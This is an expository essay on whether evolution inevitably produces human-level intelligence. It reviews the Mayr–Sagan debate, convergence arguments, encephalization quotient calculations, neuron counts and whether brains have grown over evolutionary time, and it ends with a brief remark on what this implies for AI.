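# Whether evolution inevitably produces human-level intelligence, and what the answer implies for AI

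## What the thesis claims and who disputes it

Biologists and astronomers have argued for decades over whether evolution, given enough time, will produce human-like intelligence. Some hold that natural selection repeatedly produces bigger brains and cleverer animals, so some species was bound to build machines eventually. Others hold that humans are an accident of a single lineage, and that nothing like them would have evolved if the history of life had gone slightly differently. The answer matters for the search for extraterrestrial intelligence (SETI), in which astronomers use radio telescopes to listen for signals from other civilizations. That search looks far more promising if planets with life usually end up with a species that can send signals.

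In 1995 the evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr and the astronomer Carl Sagan traded essays on this question in a newsletter of the Planetary Society, and the society's magazine, The Planetary Report (1996), reprinted them the next year. Mayr and Sagan (1996), in *A Debate Between Ernst Mayr and Carl Sagan*, agree that planets are plentiful and that life probably exists on many of them, but disagree about what happens once life exists. Sagan granted that evolution plans nothing, but held that "other things being equal, it is better to be smart than to be stupid", and he saw an overall trend toward intelligence in the fossil record. He did not think that another world had to repeat human evolution. Any creature that could build and run a radio telescope would count, and there might be a substantial chance of one evolving by any of many different routes, even if each route was unlikely.

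Mayr answered that life on Earth refutes the principle. Bacteria and other cells without a nucleus never became smart, and neither did fungi, plants or single-celled organisms with a nucleus. Among the 28 or more major groups of animals, he found intelligence only in the chordates, the group that includes vertebrates, and, with some doubt, in octopuses and their relatives. Within the chordates, high intelligence appeared only in one small subdivision of the primates. Mayr guessed that 50 billion species have existed, and only one of them founded a civilization. He thought that either selection does not favor high intelligence at all or high intelligence is extraordinarily hard to acquire.

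Sagan first replied that prokaryotes and protists are our ancestors, so they did evolve smartness. As the astronomer Charles Lineweaver points out in *Paleontological Tests* (2007), this evades Mayr's argument, which was about the lineages that stayed microbial after ours branched off and had about 3 billion years to evolve intelligence. Sagan made a better reply when he accused Mayr of using Earth as evidence that intelligence is rare while ignoring that Earth produced it.

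Mayr counted civilizations per species, while Sagan counted them per planet. If a living planet produces 50 billion species over its history, and one species in 50 billion founds a civilization, the average living planet gets one civilization, which is roughly Sagan's conclusion. But neither rate can be reliably estimated from Earth alone, because nobody would be around to count on a planet where no civilization arose. The figure of 50 billion species is also uncertain. Lineweaver, who sides with Mayr, estimates that about 100 million species have ever lived.

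### Two things called intelligence

Much of the disagreement comes from using the word "intelligence" for two different outcomes. Complex cognition is the flexible learning, problem solving, tool use and social reasoning that apes, crows, dolphins, elephants and octopuses show. Technological intelligence is the human-level ability to build complex technology and keep improving it, and only one lineage on Earth is known to have it.

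Mayr distinguished high intelligence from the "some intelligence" he credited to ravens, parrots, porpoises and monkeys, and called the step between them a very big one. Sagan tended not to separate the two. In discussing the evolution of technology, he pointed out that chimpanzees and bonobos make tools for later use, and that a bonobo named Kanzi had worked out how to make stone ones. This is good evidence of complex cognition in apes, but its relevance to building radio telescopes depends on how far apart the two abilities are, which is the point in dispute.

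The astronomer Frank Drake had already separated them in the equation that bears his name, which estimates N, the number of detectable civilizations in the galaxy:

N = N* × fp × ne × fl × fi × fc × fL

The first three terms are the number of stars, the fraction of stars with planets, and the number of suitable planets in each system. The next three are the fraction of those planets on which life arises (fl), the fraction of living planets on which an intelligent life-form evolves (fi), and the fraction of these on which a civilization able to communicate develops (fc). The last term is the share of a planet's lifetime during which such a civilization exists. A planet whose most intelligent animals were crows and dolphins might count toward fi but not fc. People often combine the two terms. Lineweaver describes public debates on the equation, at a university course he taught, in which the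 panel combined them by asking how likely life is to evolve into something that can build and operate radio telescopes.

### Three meanings of "inevitable"

"Inevitable" also needs a starting point. Someone may mean that technological intelligence is likely on any planet that has life; call this the planetary claim. A more modest version, the animal claim, is that it becomes likely once animals with nervous systems exist. More modest still is the last-step claim, that it becomes likely once some animals have complex cognition. If each stage requires the one before it, the probabilities multiply:

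P(technology given life) = P(nervous systems given life) × P(complex cognition given nervous systems) × P(technology given complex cognition)

The planetary claim requires all three factors to be high, the animal claim requires the last two, and the last-step claim requires only the last. Suppose, for illustration, that nervous systems arise on one living planet in a thousand, that complex cognition then follows nine times in ten, and that one planet in a thousand with complex cognition develops technology. Most planets with animals would then have intelligent ones, but fewer than one living planet in a million would develop technology.

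The evidence differs for each factor. The difficulty for the first is the eukaryotic cell, which has a nucleus and from which all animals, plants and fungi descend. Mayr stressed that life consisted only of prokaryotes for 2 billion years until what he called a unique event produced this cell. The Cambridge paleontologist Simon Conway Morris (2022), in *The Paradoxes of Evolutionary Convergence*, replies that evolution constantly reuses old parts. Proteins that the eukaryotic cell needs for its internal skeleton already exist in prokaryotes, and single-celled organisms had taken many of the steps toward a nervous system before brains existed. He concludes that with such building blocks in place the development is "at the very least probable". That makes the event less mysterious, but having the parts doesn't guarantee that they will combine, and in this case they seem to have done so only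 once.

Crows and octopuses are evidence about the middle factor. If complex cognition evolved separately in several groups, it is probably not very hard for animals to reach. But these animals give no reason to raise estimates of the last factor and may well be a reason to lower them, since every lineage that has had complex cognition for millions of years without developing technology is evidence that the last step does not reliably follow. Dolphins, for example, have had large brains for about 20 million years by Lineweaver's dates.

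People often confuse these three claims with a fourth, that humanoid intelligence is very likely to exist somewhere other than Earth. Richard Dawkins made this fourth claim in a comment on the biologist Jerry Coyne's blog, Why Evolution Is True. He denied that he had ever called humanoid intelligence inevitable on this planet, and said it was very likely elsewhere because there are so many stars, around ten thousand billion billion. That can be true even if all three claims about a given planet are false.

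### Convergence, contingency and the asteroid

Both camps use a few terms from evolutionary biology. Convergent evolution is the separate evolution of a similar trait in lineages whose common ancestor lacked it. Conway Morris gives the standard example of the camera eye, which vertebrates and octopuses both have, although their common ancestor had at most a simple eye-spot. An evolutionary singularity is a trait that appears to have evolved only once. Coyne gives the example of the elephant's trunk and puts human intelligence in the same class.

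Contingency is the dependence of an outcome on particular earlier events that could easily have gone otherwise. The usual example is the asteroid that hit Earth 66 million years ago, killed off the dinosaurs other than birds, and left room for the mammals. The paleontologist Stephen Jay Gould made contingency famous in *Wonderful Life* (1989), where he imagined rewinding the tape of life to the time of the Burgess Shale, a fossil bed about half a billion years old, and letting it play again. Gould thought that "the chance becomes vanishingly small that anything like human intelligence would grace the replay".

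In *Convergent minds*, Powell, Mikhalevich and Clayton describe this as a claim about how stable an outcome is across possible histories that obey the same laws of nature. On this view, small early changes, such as the extinction of one obscure ancestor of the vertebrates, send everything after them down a different path. They also note that Gould had mainly animal body plans in mind, which leaves a gap in the argument, because a world without vertebrates could still have something else that thinks. In a 1998 essay quoted in PBS's *Is Intelligent Life Inevitable?*, Gould made a simpler argument about intelligence itself. He pointed out that consciousness with language and abstract concepts evolved once, in a group of some 200 primate species, while there are more than half a million species of beetle, and he asked how anyone could call the convergent evolution of such consciousness inevitable.

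Several of the writers have described a world in which the asteroid missed, and they disagree about what would live there. Gould thinks it would have no humans and probably nothing like them. As Skeptic's *The Asteroid That Made a Mouse Into a Man* recounts, the paleontologist Dale Russell proposed in the early 1980s that one of the relatively brainy two-legged dinosaurs, such as *Troodon*, might have evolved a large brain, forward-looking eyes, an upright stance and grasping hands. Russell had a sculptor make a model of this "dinosauroid", which looks remarkably human. His thought experiment starts from an animal that already walked on two legs and had a big brain for a dinosaur. Even if it is persuasive, it supports at most a claim about what such animals might become, not about living planets in general.

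Conway Morris thinks the mammals would have prevailed even without the asteroid. They were already diversifying under the dinosaurs, and the ancestors of the primates had appeared. When the planet later cooled, the temperate zones would have suited warm-blooded animals better than reptiles, and toolmaking primates or something like them would eventually have hunted the dinosaurs until only a remnant survived in game parks and zoos. The asteroid, he thinks, only brought the result forward by about 50 million years. In a podcast interview with the physicist Sean Carroll (2022), he added that he did not much care which group got there first. Most of this is reasonable as a guess about mammals, but it assumes that dexterous, large-brained animals go on to hunt with manufactured weapons. That assumption is close to the last-step claim, which the story was supposed to help establish.

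### How far each side goes

Sagan made the planetary claim and sketched numbers for it. He put the chance of technical intelligence at about 50 percent by the time a planetary system is 5 billion years old, and perhaps close to 100 percent by 10 billion. The numbers were illustrative, and he admitted that they came from "the statistics of one". Drake argued from animals. As Lineweaver recalls their conversation on a flight, Drake said that brains had grown steadily through the fossil record in all varieties of animals, so a planet's life could produce many intelligent species given enough time. Whether brains did grow that way is a question about fossils, but Drake's conclusion can already be compared with what happened on Earth. It fits well for complex cognition and badly for technological intelligence. Dawkins also saw this difficulty. In an exchange that Scientific American published,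 he accepted that if humanoids had a certain inevitability, we should expect them to have evolved on Earth more than once.

The longest defense of the thesis is *Life's Solution: Inevitable Humans in a Lonely Universe*. In its chapter *The non-prevalence of humanoids?*, Conway Morris (2003) argued against the paleontologist George Gaylord Simpson. Simpson (1964), in *The Nonprevalence of Humanoids*, had protested against the enthusiasm for life on other worlds. By Conway Morris's account, Simpson conceded that in so large a universe many planets must have life, but denied that its history on Earth was any guide to its history elsewhere. Simpson's reason was that a long chain of causes lies behind any species. "If the causal chain had been different, Homo sapiens would not exist," he wrote (quoted on daviddarling.info).

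Sagan objected to this argument because nobody was looking for *Homo sapiens* on other planets. He was right that the improbability of one exact species shows nothing about how improbable it is that some comparably intelligent species would evolve. But Simpson had anticipated the objection. According to a passage on the website Counterbalance, he asked whether a quite different but comparably intelligent being might evolve under another history, and he still judged contact with one extremely unlikely.

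Lineweaver disputes the idea of the "same job". He argues that Sagan defined the functional equivalent of a human so narrowly that only one species on Earth qualifies, then assumed the category was broad enough to have members all over the galaxy. He also asks who filled the niche for intelligence a billion years ago, if it is a permanent one. Coyne objects that evolution doesn't fill every niche. Snakes, for example, have had around 125 million years to start eating grass and never have. These objections are fair, and they put the burden of proof on Sagan's side. But they don't show that functional equivalents of humans are absent elsewhere, because any trait that has evolved many times had at some point evolved only once.

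People who doubt that human-level intelligence is inevitable can still think the search for extraterrestrial intelligence (SETI) is worthwhile. Gould signed a petition supporting SETI that Sagan organized in 1982, and Lineweaver supports the search because, he says, it is cheap and he may be wrong. Mayr was the exception, and put the chance of success at practically zero.

### Conway Morris on animal minds

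Conway Morris later began to stress how limited animal minds are, and some readers thought he was retreating from his earlier position. Smithsonian magazine's *Are Humans Freaks of Nature?* reported on a talk he gave in Tokyo and said it seemed to conflict with parts of his 2003 book. In his view, crows and chimpanzees use tools but will never match humans in introspection or abstraction.

He maintains the main thesis in his own writing. The 2022 paper calls the evolution of something like a human "an inevitability", though he told Carroll, a little more cautiously, that it was pretty likely on most planets. He also insists in the paper that the cognitive gulf between humans and other animals is real, and he gave examples in the interview. Crows can learn to raise the water in a tube by dropping in pebbles, but they do not grasp a hidden connection between two tubes that a fairly young child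 soon works out. Chimpanzees may need three years to learn to crack nuts because, he says, their mothers never correct them. Other researchers would dispute some of this.

If he is right about the gulf, though, he has weakened his own case. His evidence for inevitability was convergence, and the convergent minds belong to crows, parrots, dolphins and apes. The wider the gap between those minds and ours, the less we can infer from their repeated appearance about the chances of technological intelligence. He asks why the change happened only in our lineage, finds the standard explanations irrelevant, and looks for an answer in myth, music and a sense of the transcendent. He similarly treats the absence of alien visitors as a paradox that may show the universe is more than material. Coyne considers the whole thesis disguised theology, and Conway Morris openly says he is a Christian looking for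 congruence between his faith and the history of life. But Dawkins, an atheist, endorses much of the argument from convergence, so one can judge that argument without settling any religious questions.

The dispute matters for artificial intelligence because evolution produced our only clear example of technological intelligence. If ordinary animal brains readily evolve into brains like ours, engineers have some reason to think the problem is tractable. If that took a run of rare accidents, human intelligence shows that such minds are possible but not how hard they are to build. The reasons other clever animals didn't develop technological intelligence also matter, because obstacles such as a brain's energy needs or a lack of hands might not stop a machine.

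## How brain size is compared across species

Drake's claim that brains grew steadily through the fossil record assumes that researchers can compare the brains of very different animals. Brain weight alone is a poor measure of intelligence because heavier animals usually have heavier brains, whether or not they are clever. Mahon (2024), in *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex*, gives 1,350 to 1,400 grams for the average human brain, up to 6,000 for an elephant's and up to 9,200 for a sperm whale's. Gorillas and oxen both have brains of about 500 grams, but they behave very differently.

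Dividing brain mass by body mass overcorrects for body size. Larger species have larger brains, but brain mass rises more slowly than body mass across species, so small animals tend to have higher ratios. The brain makes up about 2 percent of a human's mass but as much as 10 percent of a shrew's.

### The encephalization quotient

Harry Jerison, who measured living and fossil brains for decades, used a correction that falls between these two extremes. His encephalization quotient (EQ) divides an animal's actual brain mass by the brain mass expected for a mammal of its body mass. With his equation for the expected brain, as van Schaik, Jacobs and colleagues (2024) state it in *Short-term memory, attentional control and brain size in primates*, the formula is:

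EQ = E / (0.12 × P^(2/3))

E is brain mass and P is body mass, both in grams. An animal with an EQ of 1 has the brain expected for its size, and an animal with an EQ of 2 has twice that.

The exponent comes from geometry. If a body grows without changing shape, its surface area increases as the two-thirds power of its volume. Jerison thought of the brain as turning information about a three-dimensional body into two-dimensional maps, so he expected brain size to grow as an area does. A mammal eight times as heavy as another should then have a brain four times as heavy. *Digitized endocasts and brains* (Jerison, Early and colleagues, 2025), published after his death, still sets the exponent at exactly 2/3 for this theoretical reason instead of estimating it from data.

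For a human with a 1,350-gram brain and a 65-kilogram body, raising the body mass in grams to the two-thirds power gives about 1,617. Multiplying that by 0.12 gives an expected brain mass of 194 grams, so the EQ is 1,350 / 194, or about 7. A bottlenose dolphin with a 1,600-gram brain and a 200-kilogram body has an expected brain mass of 410 grams and an EQ of about 3.9. The human brain is lighter than the dolphin's but much larger relative to what is expected for its body size.

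### Why published figures disagree

Lineweaver puts both humans and dolphins at an EQ of about 8. *The elephant brain in numbers* gives 7 to 8 for humans but only about 3 for whales and dolphins, and Mahon gives 4 to 5 for two dolphin species. Some of this spread comes from the exponent, which Mahon reports has ranged from about 0.55 to 0.8 across studies. The table shows how the EQs of the human and dolphin above change with the exponent, keeping Jerison's expected brain mass of 12 grams for a 1-kilogram mammal.

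| Exponent | Human EQ | Dolphin EQ | Human EQ divided by dolphin EQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 11.3 | 7.2 | 1.6 |
| 2/3 | 7.0 | 3.9 | 1.8 |
| 3/4 | 4.9 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| 0.8 | 4.0 | 1.9 | 2.1 |

An animal's EQ also depends on the reference group. According to *A Comparative Perspective on the Cerebello-Cerebral System and Its Link to Cognition*, humans have an EQ of about seven compared with mammals in general but only three compared with other primates, because primates as a group have large brains for their bodies. If only the group's average changes, every animal's EQ changes by the same factor and the ranking stays the same. But the exponent usually changes too, and then the ranking can change.

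Finally, EQ depends on the body mass assumed for the animal. *Assessing Relevance of External Cognitive Measures* puts a bottlenose dolphin's brain at 1.25 percent of its body mass. With a 1,600-gram brain, that implies a body of 128 kilograms and raises the EQ from 3.9 to about 5.2. To reach 8 under Jerison's formula, the dolphin would have to weigh about 68 kilograms, roughly as much as a person. None of the usual choices gives dolphins and humans equal EQs, so Lineweaver's figure for dolphins is probably too high. His argument against convergence doesn't depend on that figure, and a lower one would, if anything, strengthen it.

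### The curve in the data

All these calculations assume that one exponent holds for animals of every size, which would make a graph of log brain mass against log body mass a straight line. Venditti, Baker and Barton (2024), in *Co-evolutionary dynamics of mammalian brain and body size*, tested this assumption on 1,504 mammal species and found a curve instead. Among larger mammals, brain mass rises less with body mass than a straight line predicts.

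The same researchers looked beyond mammals in *Macroevolutionary brain scaling is a microevolutionary metaphenomenon* (Baker, Barton and Venditti, 2025), which used 4,679 species in seven animal classes, from insects to whales. They fitted a curve whose slope falls by about 0.03 for every tenfold increase in body mass. This small change adds up because body mass in their data spans nearly 12 orders of magnitude. The curve fitted much better than a single straight line, and also better than a separate straight line for each class. Giving each class its own curve did not improve the fit further. When they divided the animals into 51 smaller groups, only five departed significantly from the common curve.

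For a sperm whale, the straight line predicts a brain of about 12 kilograms and the curve predicts about 7. The actual figure in the data is about 7.8 kilograms, which is about a third smaller than the line predicts but slightly larger than the curve predicts.

Baker and colleagues conclude that the curve is a by-product of variation within species. They examined how steeply brain mass rises with body mass among members of the same species, using 376 vertebrate species with at least ten measured individuals each. The rise is generally shallower within species than across them, and shallower still in species with large bodies. When they accounted for these differences in a model, the curve across species disappeared.

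This leaves the curve better established than its cause, because nobody knows why the relation flattens within large species. Differences in metabolic rate or neuron number do not account for the curve in mammals. Body size also explains little of the variation in the within-species slopes, about 4 percent among species in which larger individuals have larger brains.

The finding undermines EQ mainly for comparisons between animals of very different sizes. A fixed exponent makes the largest animals look small-brained for their size, so part of the low EQ of great whales is an artifact of the method. Elephants are harder to judge because they do not fit the common curve well. The finding also undermines comparisons between whole orders of mammals. Biologists had found different slopes in different orders and proposed a separate biological explanation for each, but Venditti and colleagues found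 that the slopes mostly vary with body size. A comparison between a human and a chimpanzee hardly changes, since their bodies are similar in mass.

### Whether EQ measures intelligence

Even a perfect correction for body size might not measure intelligence. The usual argument for EQ is that an animal needs a certain amount of brain to run its body and can use the rest for thinking. But EQ is a ratio, so it can change when the brain does not. If a lineage's body mass halves and its brain stays the same, its EQ rises by 59 percent. *Why big brains?* raises the possibility that high or low quotients sometimes reflect recent changes in body size. EQ rankings can also conflict with researchers' judgments of ability. By Mahon's figures, capuchin monkeys have EQs of 2.4 to 4.8, while chimpanzees and gorillas have 1.5 to 3, though researchers often consider the apes more able.

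A better check is to give many species the same tasks and see which measure of the brain best predicts their scores. *The evolution of self-control* (MacLean et al., 2014) did this with 567 animals from 36 species. In one task, an animal learned to take food from an opaque tube by reaching in at the end. The experimenters then swapped in a transparent tube, and the animal had to reach in at the end again instead of grabbing straight at the food it could see. In the other task, the animal watched the food being moved from its usual container to a different one and had to search the new one. Absolute brain volume was the best predictor of the scores, ahead of brain size relative to body size.

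The result is weaker than the number of species suggests. Of the 36 species, 23 were primates, and *Self-control has a social role in primates, but not in other mammals* points out that the correlation with brain size is significant only in monkeys and apes, with no sign of it in the other mammals. Beran (2015), in *The comparative science of "self-control"*, also doubts that such tasks reveal much about how self-control evolved, because the animals never had to give up a small reward now for a larger one later.

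Van Schaik and colleagues reached a similar result with a memory test. They reanalyzed data from 421 individuals of 41 primate species. Each animal watched an experimenter hide a reward under one of three identical cups, then had to pick the right cup either immediately or after 15 or 30 seconds. Brain mass predicted average performance, but in the full sample the effect was marginal (p = 0.04) and did not survive a correction for multiple tests. Among the 11 species with at least ten tested animals, the effect was very strong. EQ did not predict performance in either sample (p = 0.45 and 0.50). Eleven species is a small sample to draw conclusions from, but the fit improved steadily as they dropped the poorly sampled species, as one would expect if noise had been hiding a real relation.

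It is less clear that the test measured memory. Primates with large brains did better even with no delay, when there was almost nothing to remember, and as delays grew longer, their scores fell at about the same rate as the others'. Van Schaik and colleagues suspect that attention explains part of the difference.

Absolute brain size can't fully explain differences in intelligence, or whales and elephants would be smarter than humans. In *Bigger is smarter* (2007), the researcher Robert Deaner called it "almost certainly a mistake" to control completely for body size, but he thought some correction was probably needed. He gave the example that men have larger brains than women on average, yet there are no consistent sex differences in IQ.

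*A farewell to EQ* uses the same kind of comparison to find a smaller correction for body size. In some primate species, males are much heavier than females. If the two sexes are about equally clever, which seems reasonable but is hard to test, the difference in their brains shows how much extra brain a larger body needs. This gives an exponent of about 0.27, far below Jerison's 2/3. The resulting measure fits primate test scores better than EQ does, so for primates, at least, EQ appears to remove much of the variation in brain size that predicts performance. Applying this exponent to the human and dolphin above would shrink the human lead from about 80 percent to about 14 percent.

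### Small brains with many neurons

Absolute brain size can predict performance within one group of animals but fail to predict it between groups, as tests on birds show. In *Ravens, New Caledonian crows and jackdaws parallel great apes in motor self-regulation*, Kabadayi, Taylor and colleagues (2016) gave the transparent-tube task to three species that MacLean and colleagues had not tested. Each bird had ten trials. The five ravens succeeded every time, the ten jackdaws averaged 97 percent and the ten New Caledonian crows averaged 92 percent. In the earlier study, chimpanzees had scored 100 percent and gorillas 94 percent. A chimpanzee's brain has a volume of about 368 cubic centimeters, a raven's 14.5 and a jackdaw's 5.2. Yet among the ten bird species with data, those with larger brains tended to score better, and absolute volume predicted scores better than relative volume did.

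One possible reason is that the number of neurons in a gram of brain varies between species. Researchers can count neurons by breaking brain tissue down into a suspension of cell nuclei and counting the nuclei in samples of it. *The evolution of brain neuron numbers in amniotes* (Kverková, Marhounová and colleagues, 2022) compiles such counts for 251 species of reptiles, birds and mammals. On average, a bird or mammal has a brain six to eight times as large as that of a reptile of the same body mass, but about 20 times as many neurons. A 4.5-gram songbird, the goldcrest, has about 164 million neurons, while a 90-kilogram Nile crocodile has about 83 million.

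Even among birds and mammals, monkeys and apes have unusually many neurons for the size of their brains, as does a large group of birds that includes songbirds, parrots, owls and hawks. *Parrots have evolved a primate-like telencephalic-midbrain-cerebellar circuit* notes that neurons are packed more densely in parrots and songbirds than in mammals, especially in the pallium, the part of a bird's forebrain that corresponds to the mammalian cortex. Kverková and colleagues conclude that brain size alone, whether absolute or relative to body size, is not enough to determine how much processing a brain can do.

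Whales rank lower by neuron count than by brain mass. *Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale* estimates that a minke whale's cortex has about a third as many neurons as a gorilla's or orangutan's, which has 8 to 9 billion. On that basis, it places large-brained whales and dolphins between monkeys and great apes in expected ability. It notes that the share of cortical neurons doing associative work may differ between whales and primates, which would change the estimate of ability.

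Dense neurons probably don't explain the ravens' perfect score, though. Kverková and colleagues found that ravens' wider group has about as many neurons for a given brain mass as monkeys and apes do. A raven should therefore still have far fewer neurons than a chimpanzee, yet it matched the chimpanzee's score. A simpler explanation is that the task was too easy to separate them, since no species can score above 100 percent. Experience may also have helped. The birds had all met transparent surfaces before, and in four of the seven bird species from the earlier study, scores improved over the ten trials, as if the animals were still learning about such surfaces.

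Few studies have directly tested neuron counts against cognitive performance. Primate data can't show whether neuron count predicts performance better than brain size does, because primates' estimated neuron counts and brain sizes are almost perfectly correlated (above 0.98, according to van Schaik and colleagues). Birds are more useful in principle, but *Recent developments in parrot cognition* describes a survey in which more innovative species had both more neurons in the pallium and larger brains, in absolute and relative terms. The survey therefore supports all three measures.

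Whether species with larger brains perform better can depend as much on the task as on how brain size is measured. *Problem-solving skills are predicted by technical innovations in the wild* tested 203 birds from 15 species of passerines, the order that includes songbirds. Species with larger brains were better at extracting food from puzzles, but they were no better at learning which cue signaled food, at relearning when the cues switched, or at self-control. In *Group Size Predicts Social but Not Nonsocial Cognition in Lemurs*, neither absolute nor relative brain size predicted how well lemurs did on a social task. These results are easier to explain if species differ in several abilities that depend on different parts of the brain than if intelligence is a single quantity that increases with brain size.

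### What a fossil skull can show

Brains rot, so paleontologists study those of extinct animals from endocasts, which are casts of the space inside the skull. Some form naturally when sediment fills the skull and hardens. Researchers make others from plaster or latex, or digitally from CT scans. In mammals and birds the brain nearly fills this space, so an endocast gives a good estimate of brain size, though a slightly high one because the space also holds membranes, blood vessels and fluid.

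A mammal's endocast may also preserve the rhinal fissure, a groove along the lower edge of the neocortex. The neocortex is the layered outer part of the brain that matters most for complex behavior. Researchers can use the groove to estimate how much of the brain's surface was neocortex, though less reliably than they can estimate volume. Jerison and colleagues measured two endocasts of an extinct primate, *Adapis parisiensis*. The volumes were 8.2 and 7.85 milliliters, but neocortex covered 43 percent of the surface in one and 53 percent in the other.

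Fossil EQs have an additional source of error because researchers must estimate the animal's body mass from its bones. For the *Australopithecus africanus* skull from Taung in South Africa, Jerison and colleagues use a brain of 440 milliliters and a body of 40 kilograms, which gives an EQ of 3.1. A 30-kilogram body would give an EQ of 3.8. Jerison's coauthors say they could not trace the sources for all the body masses he used and do not know how he dealt with incomplete casts.

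Brain size is harder to estimate in reptiles and dinosaurs, since their brains may have filled much less of the skull. In 2023 the neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel used endocasts to estimate neuron numbers in dinosaurs and proposed that *Tyrannosaurus rex* shared key cognitive features with monkeys and apes. Caspar, Gutiérrez‐Ibáñez and colleagues (2025), in *Endothermy, neuron counts, and other issues*, reject that comparison. Fossil bones don't show how densely neurons were packed, and even the size of a tyrannosaur's brain is uncertain. They add that neuron numbers rise with body mass in living birds and mammals, so a high count in a very large animal doesn't necessarily mean it was intelligent. Other researchers have criticized much of their work but agree that neuron estimates for dinosaurs are unreliable.

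Brain size can be a misleading guide to a species' abilities even when it is measured accurately. *Homo floresiensis* was a human relative about a meter tall that lived on the Indonesian island of Flores until roughly 50,000 years ago. Its brain was about 430 cubic centimeters, within the range of living great apes, yet Mahon credits the species with sophisticated tools.

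## Whether brains have tended to grow over evolutionary time

Drake and Sagan both thought the fossil record showed a trend toward bigger brains. Lineweaver traces this belief mainly to Jerison's work. He reproduces an updated version of Jerison's 1976 graph, which shows the relative brain size, measured by encephalization quotient (EQ), of groups of vertebrates over the past 200 million years.

All the lines on the chart start near the bottom. The line for birds and the line for carnivores and hoofed mammals both rise, and the lines for dolphins and humans end far above the rest. By Lineweaver's figures, the last common ancestor of humans, dolphins, carnivores and hoofed mammals lived about 85 million years ago and had an EQ of about 0.2. Carnivores and hoofed mammals now average about 1. If the human EQ is about 7, EQ in our lineage has risen about 35-fold since that ancestor.

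Drake thought the trend was strong enough to continue through mass extinctions. He told Lineweaver that extinctions may even speed it up, because animals with better brains are better able to save themselves when their environment suddenly changes. The Marsh–Lartet rule is biologists' old name for the claim that relative brain size tends to increase as mammals evolve.

### Problems with Jerison's graph

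Lineweaver objects that we chose to graph EQ because humans have the highest one. If a living species has an extreme value of some trait, its ancestors almost certainly had less extreme values, so a graph of its ancestry will show a trend. He drew a matching graph for elephants, showing nose length divided by body length (the "nasalization quotient") over the same 200 million years. The line leading to elephants climbs just as the human line does in Jerison's graph, and most other lines stay flat. Nobody concludes from this that evolution tends to produce trunks. Humans also have unusually small olfactory lobes, the parts of the brain that handle smell, so the same reasoning would show that evolution tends to shrink them.

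This is a good reason to ignore the human line when looking for a general trend, but not to ignore the other lines that rise. Lineweaver redraws Jerison's graph without three rising lines (birds, dolphins, and the carnivores and hoofed mammals) and points out that every remaining line except ours is flat. But that is only because he removed the other lines that weren't flat. He argues separately that the increases in those three lines were not independent of one another.

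Lineweaver also objects to how the graph divides the animals. The human and dolphin lines each stand for one species, while the line for archaic mammals stands for thousands and the line for lower vertebrates for tens of thousands. A reader who sees several rising lines and several flat ones may think brains grew in about half of all cases. He expects that a graph with a line for every species would be mostly flat, with only a small share rising or falling. He doesn't have the data to show this, but he is right that a fair test has to include many species and weight them equally.

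### Passive and driven trends

Average brain size could have increased even if most lineages had no tendency to evolve bigger brains. The introductory review *Evolutionary Trends* explains the distinction that the paleobiologist Daniel McShea drew in 1994 between driven and passive trends. In a driven trend, most lineages change in the same direction. In a passive trend, lineages change in different directions, but the group's average or maximum still rises because lineages can't go below a lower limit.

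*Evolutionary Trends* illustrates this with body size. Suppose a group begins with an ancestor close to the smallest size at which such an animal can live. Its descendants can be much larger but only slightly smaller, so the average size rises as the group diversifies, even if larger animals have no advantage. Brains plausibly have a lower limit too, since an animal needs enough brain to breathe, move and feed.

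A simple model shows how large this effect can be. Take 1,000 lineages that all start at the lower limit of relative brain size. At each step, the natural logarithm of a lineage's relative brain size goes up or down by the same small amount with equal probability, except that a lineage at the limit can't go lower. Let the process run until the typical spread, meaning the standard deviation the lineages would have if there were no limit, reaches 1. The lineages' distances above the limit then follow the upper half of a bell curve:

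average distance = √(2/π) ≈ 0.8

expected largest distance among 1,000 lineages ≈ 3.4

Although no lineage had any tendency to evolve a larger relative brain size, the lineage with the largest has reached about 30 times its starting value, since e^3.4 is about 30. The median lineage's relative brain size has only about doubled.

The top lineage's history would also look like steady progress. A lineage chosen because it ended 3.4 units above the limit would, on average, have been about 1.7 units above it halfway through. The average path of many such lineages would be a nearly straight climb. This is a numerical version of Lineweaver's elephant argument. The 30-fold rise is close to the 35-fold rise in our own ancestry, but that is a coincidence, because the spread of 1 is an assumption, not a measurement.

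### How to tell them apart

Paleobiologists have three main tests for separating passive from driven trends, and the model shows what each of them can detect.

One test is to track the smallest members of the group. In a passive trend the minimum stays near the limit, and in the model about 80 of the 1,000 lineages end within about 10 percent of it. In a strongly driven trend the minimum rises along with the rest of the group. But this test can miss a weaker drive. If all the lineages drifted upward by 2 units on average, with the same random spread of 1, the typical lineage would become about seven times as brainy, but roughly 20 of the 1,000 would still be close to where they started.

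Researchers can avoid this problem by looking at a subgroup whose founder was already far above the limit. The limit doesn't affect these animals, so they should spread about equally in both directions if the trend is passive, and be lopsided in the same direction as the whole group if it is driven. A real trend can be a mixture of the two, and Wang (2001), in *Quantifying Passive and Driven Large-Scale Evolutionary Trends*, extended this comparison to separate the passive part from the driven part. He applied it to body size in fossil rodents and to muscle geometry in brachiopods, a group of shelled sea animals.

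The most direct test is to compare ancestors with their descendants and count how often the descendants are larger. *Evolutionary Trends* warns that the choice of ancestor matters, because the descendants of an ancestor near the lower limit will probably be larger whether the trend is passive or driven. In the model, a lineage that starts at the limit can't end below it, while one that starts 2 units above it goes down about as often as it goes up. Comparing modern mammals with the tiny-brained animals of 200 million years ago is therefore almost useless for distinguishing a passive trend from a driven one.

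Whether a trend is passive or driven can also depend on the size of the group. According to *Evolutionary Trends*, a trend can be passive across a whole group even though every branch within it is driven, if some branches are driven up and others down. Even a driven trend toward larger brains doesn't show that selection favored intelligence, because brains could grow for some other reason, such as better vision or hearing.

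### Which mammals show a trend

In the largest recent test for mammals, Venditti and colleagues related brain mass to body mass with a curve instead of the usual straight line. After using this curve to correct for body size, they asked whether relative brain size had tended to rise along the branches of the mammal family tree.

They first estimated how fast relative brain size had evolved on each branch of the tree, then lengthened the branches where it changed quickly and shortened those where it changed slowly. The adjusted branch lengths from the root to a living species add up to the total change in its ancestors' relative brain size, counting both increases and decreases. If increases and decreases were equally likely, species with more total change would not, on average, have larger brains for their bodies. If the species with the most change do have the largest brains for their bodies,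 most of that change must have been upward.

Across all mammals, species whose lineages had undergone more evolutionary change had larger brains relative to body size. But when Venditti and colleagues let the relation differ between orders, they found it only in primates (slope 2.07), carnivores (1.85) and rodents (1.00). No other order showed a significant trend, and neither did the other mammals taken together. The researchers concluded that the Marsh–Lartet rule is not a general rule of mammal evolution.

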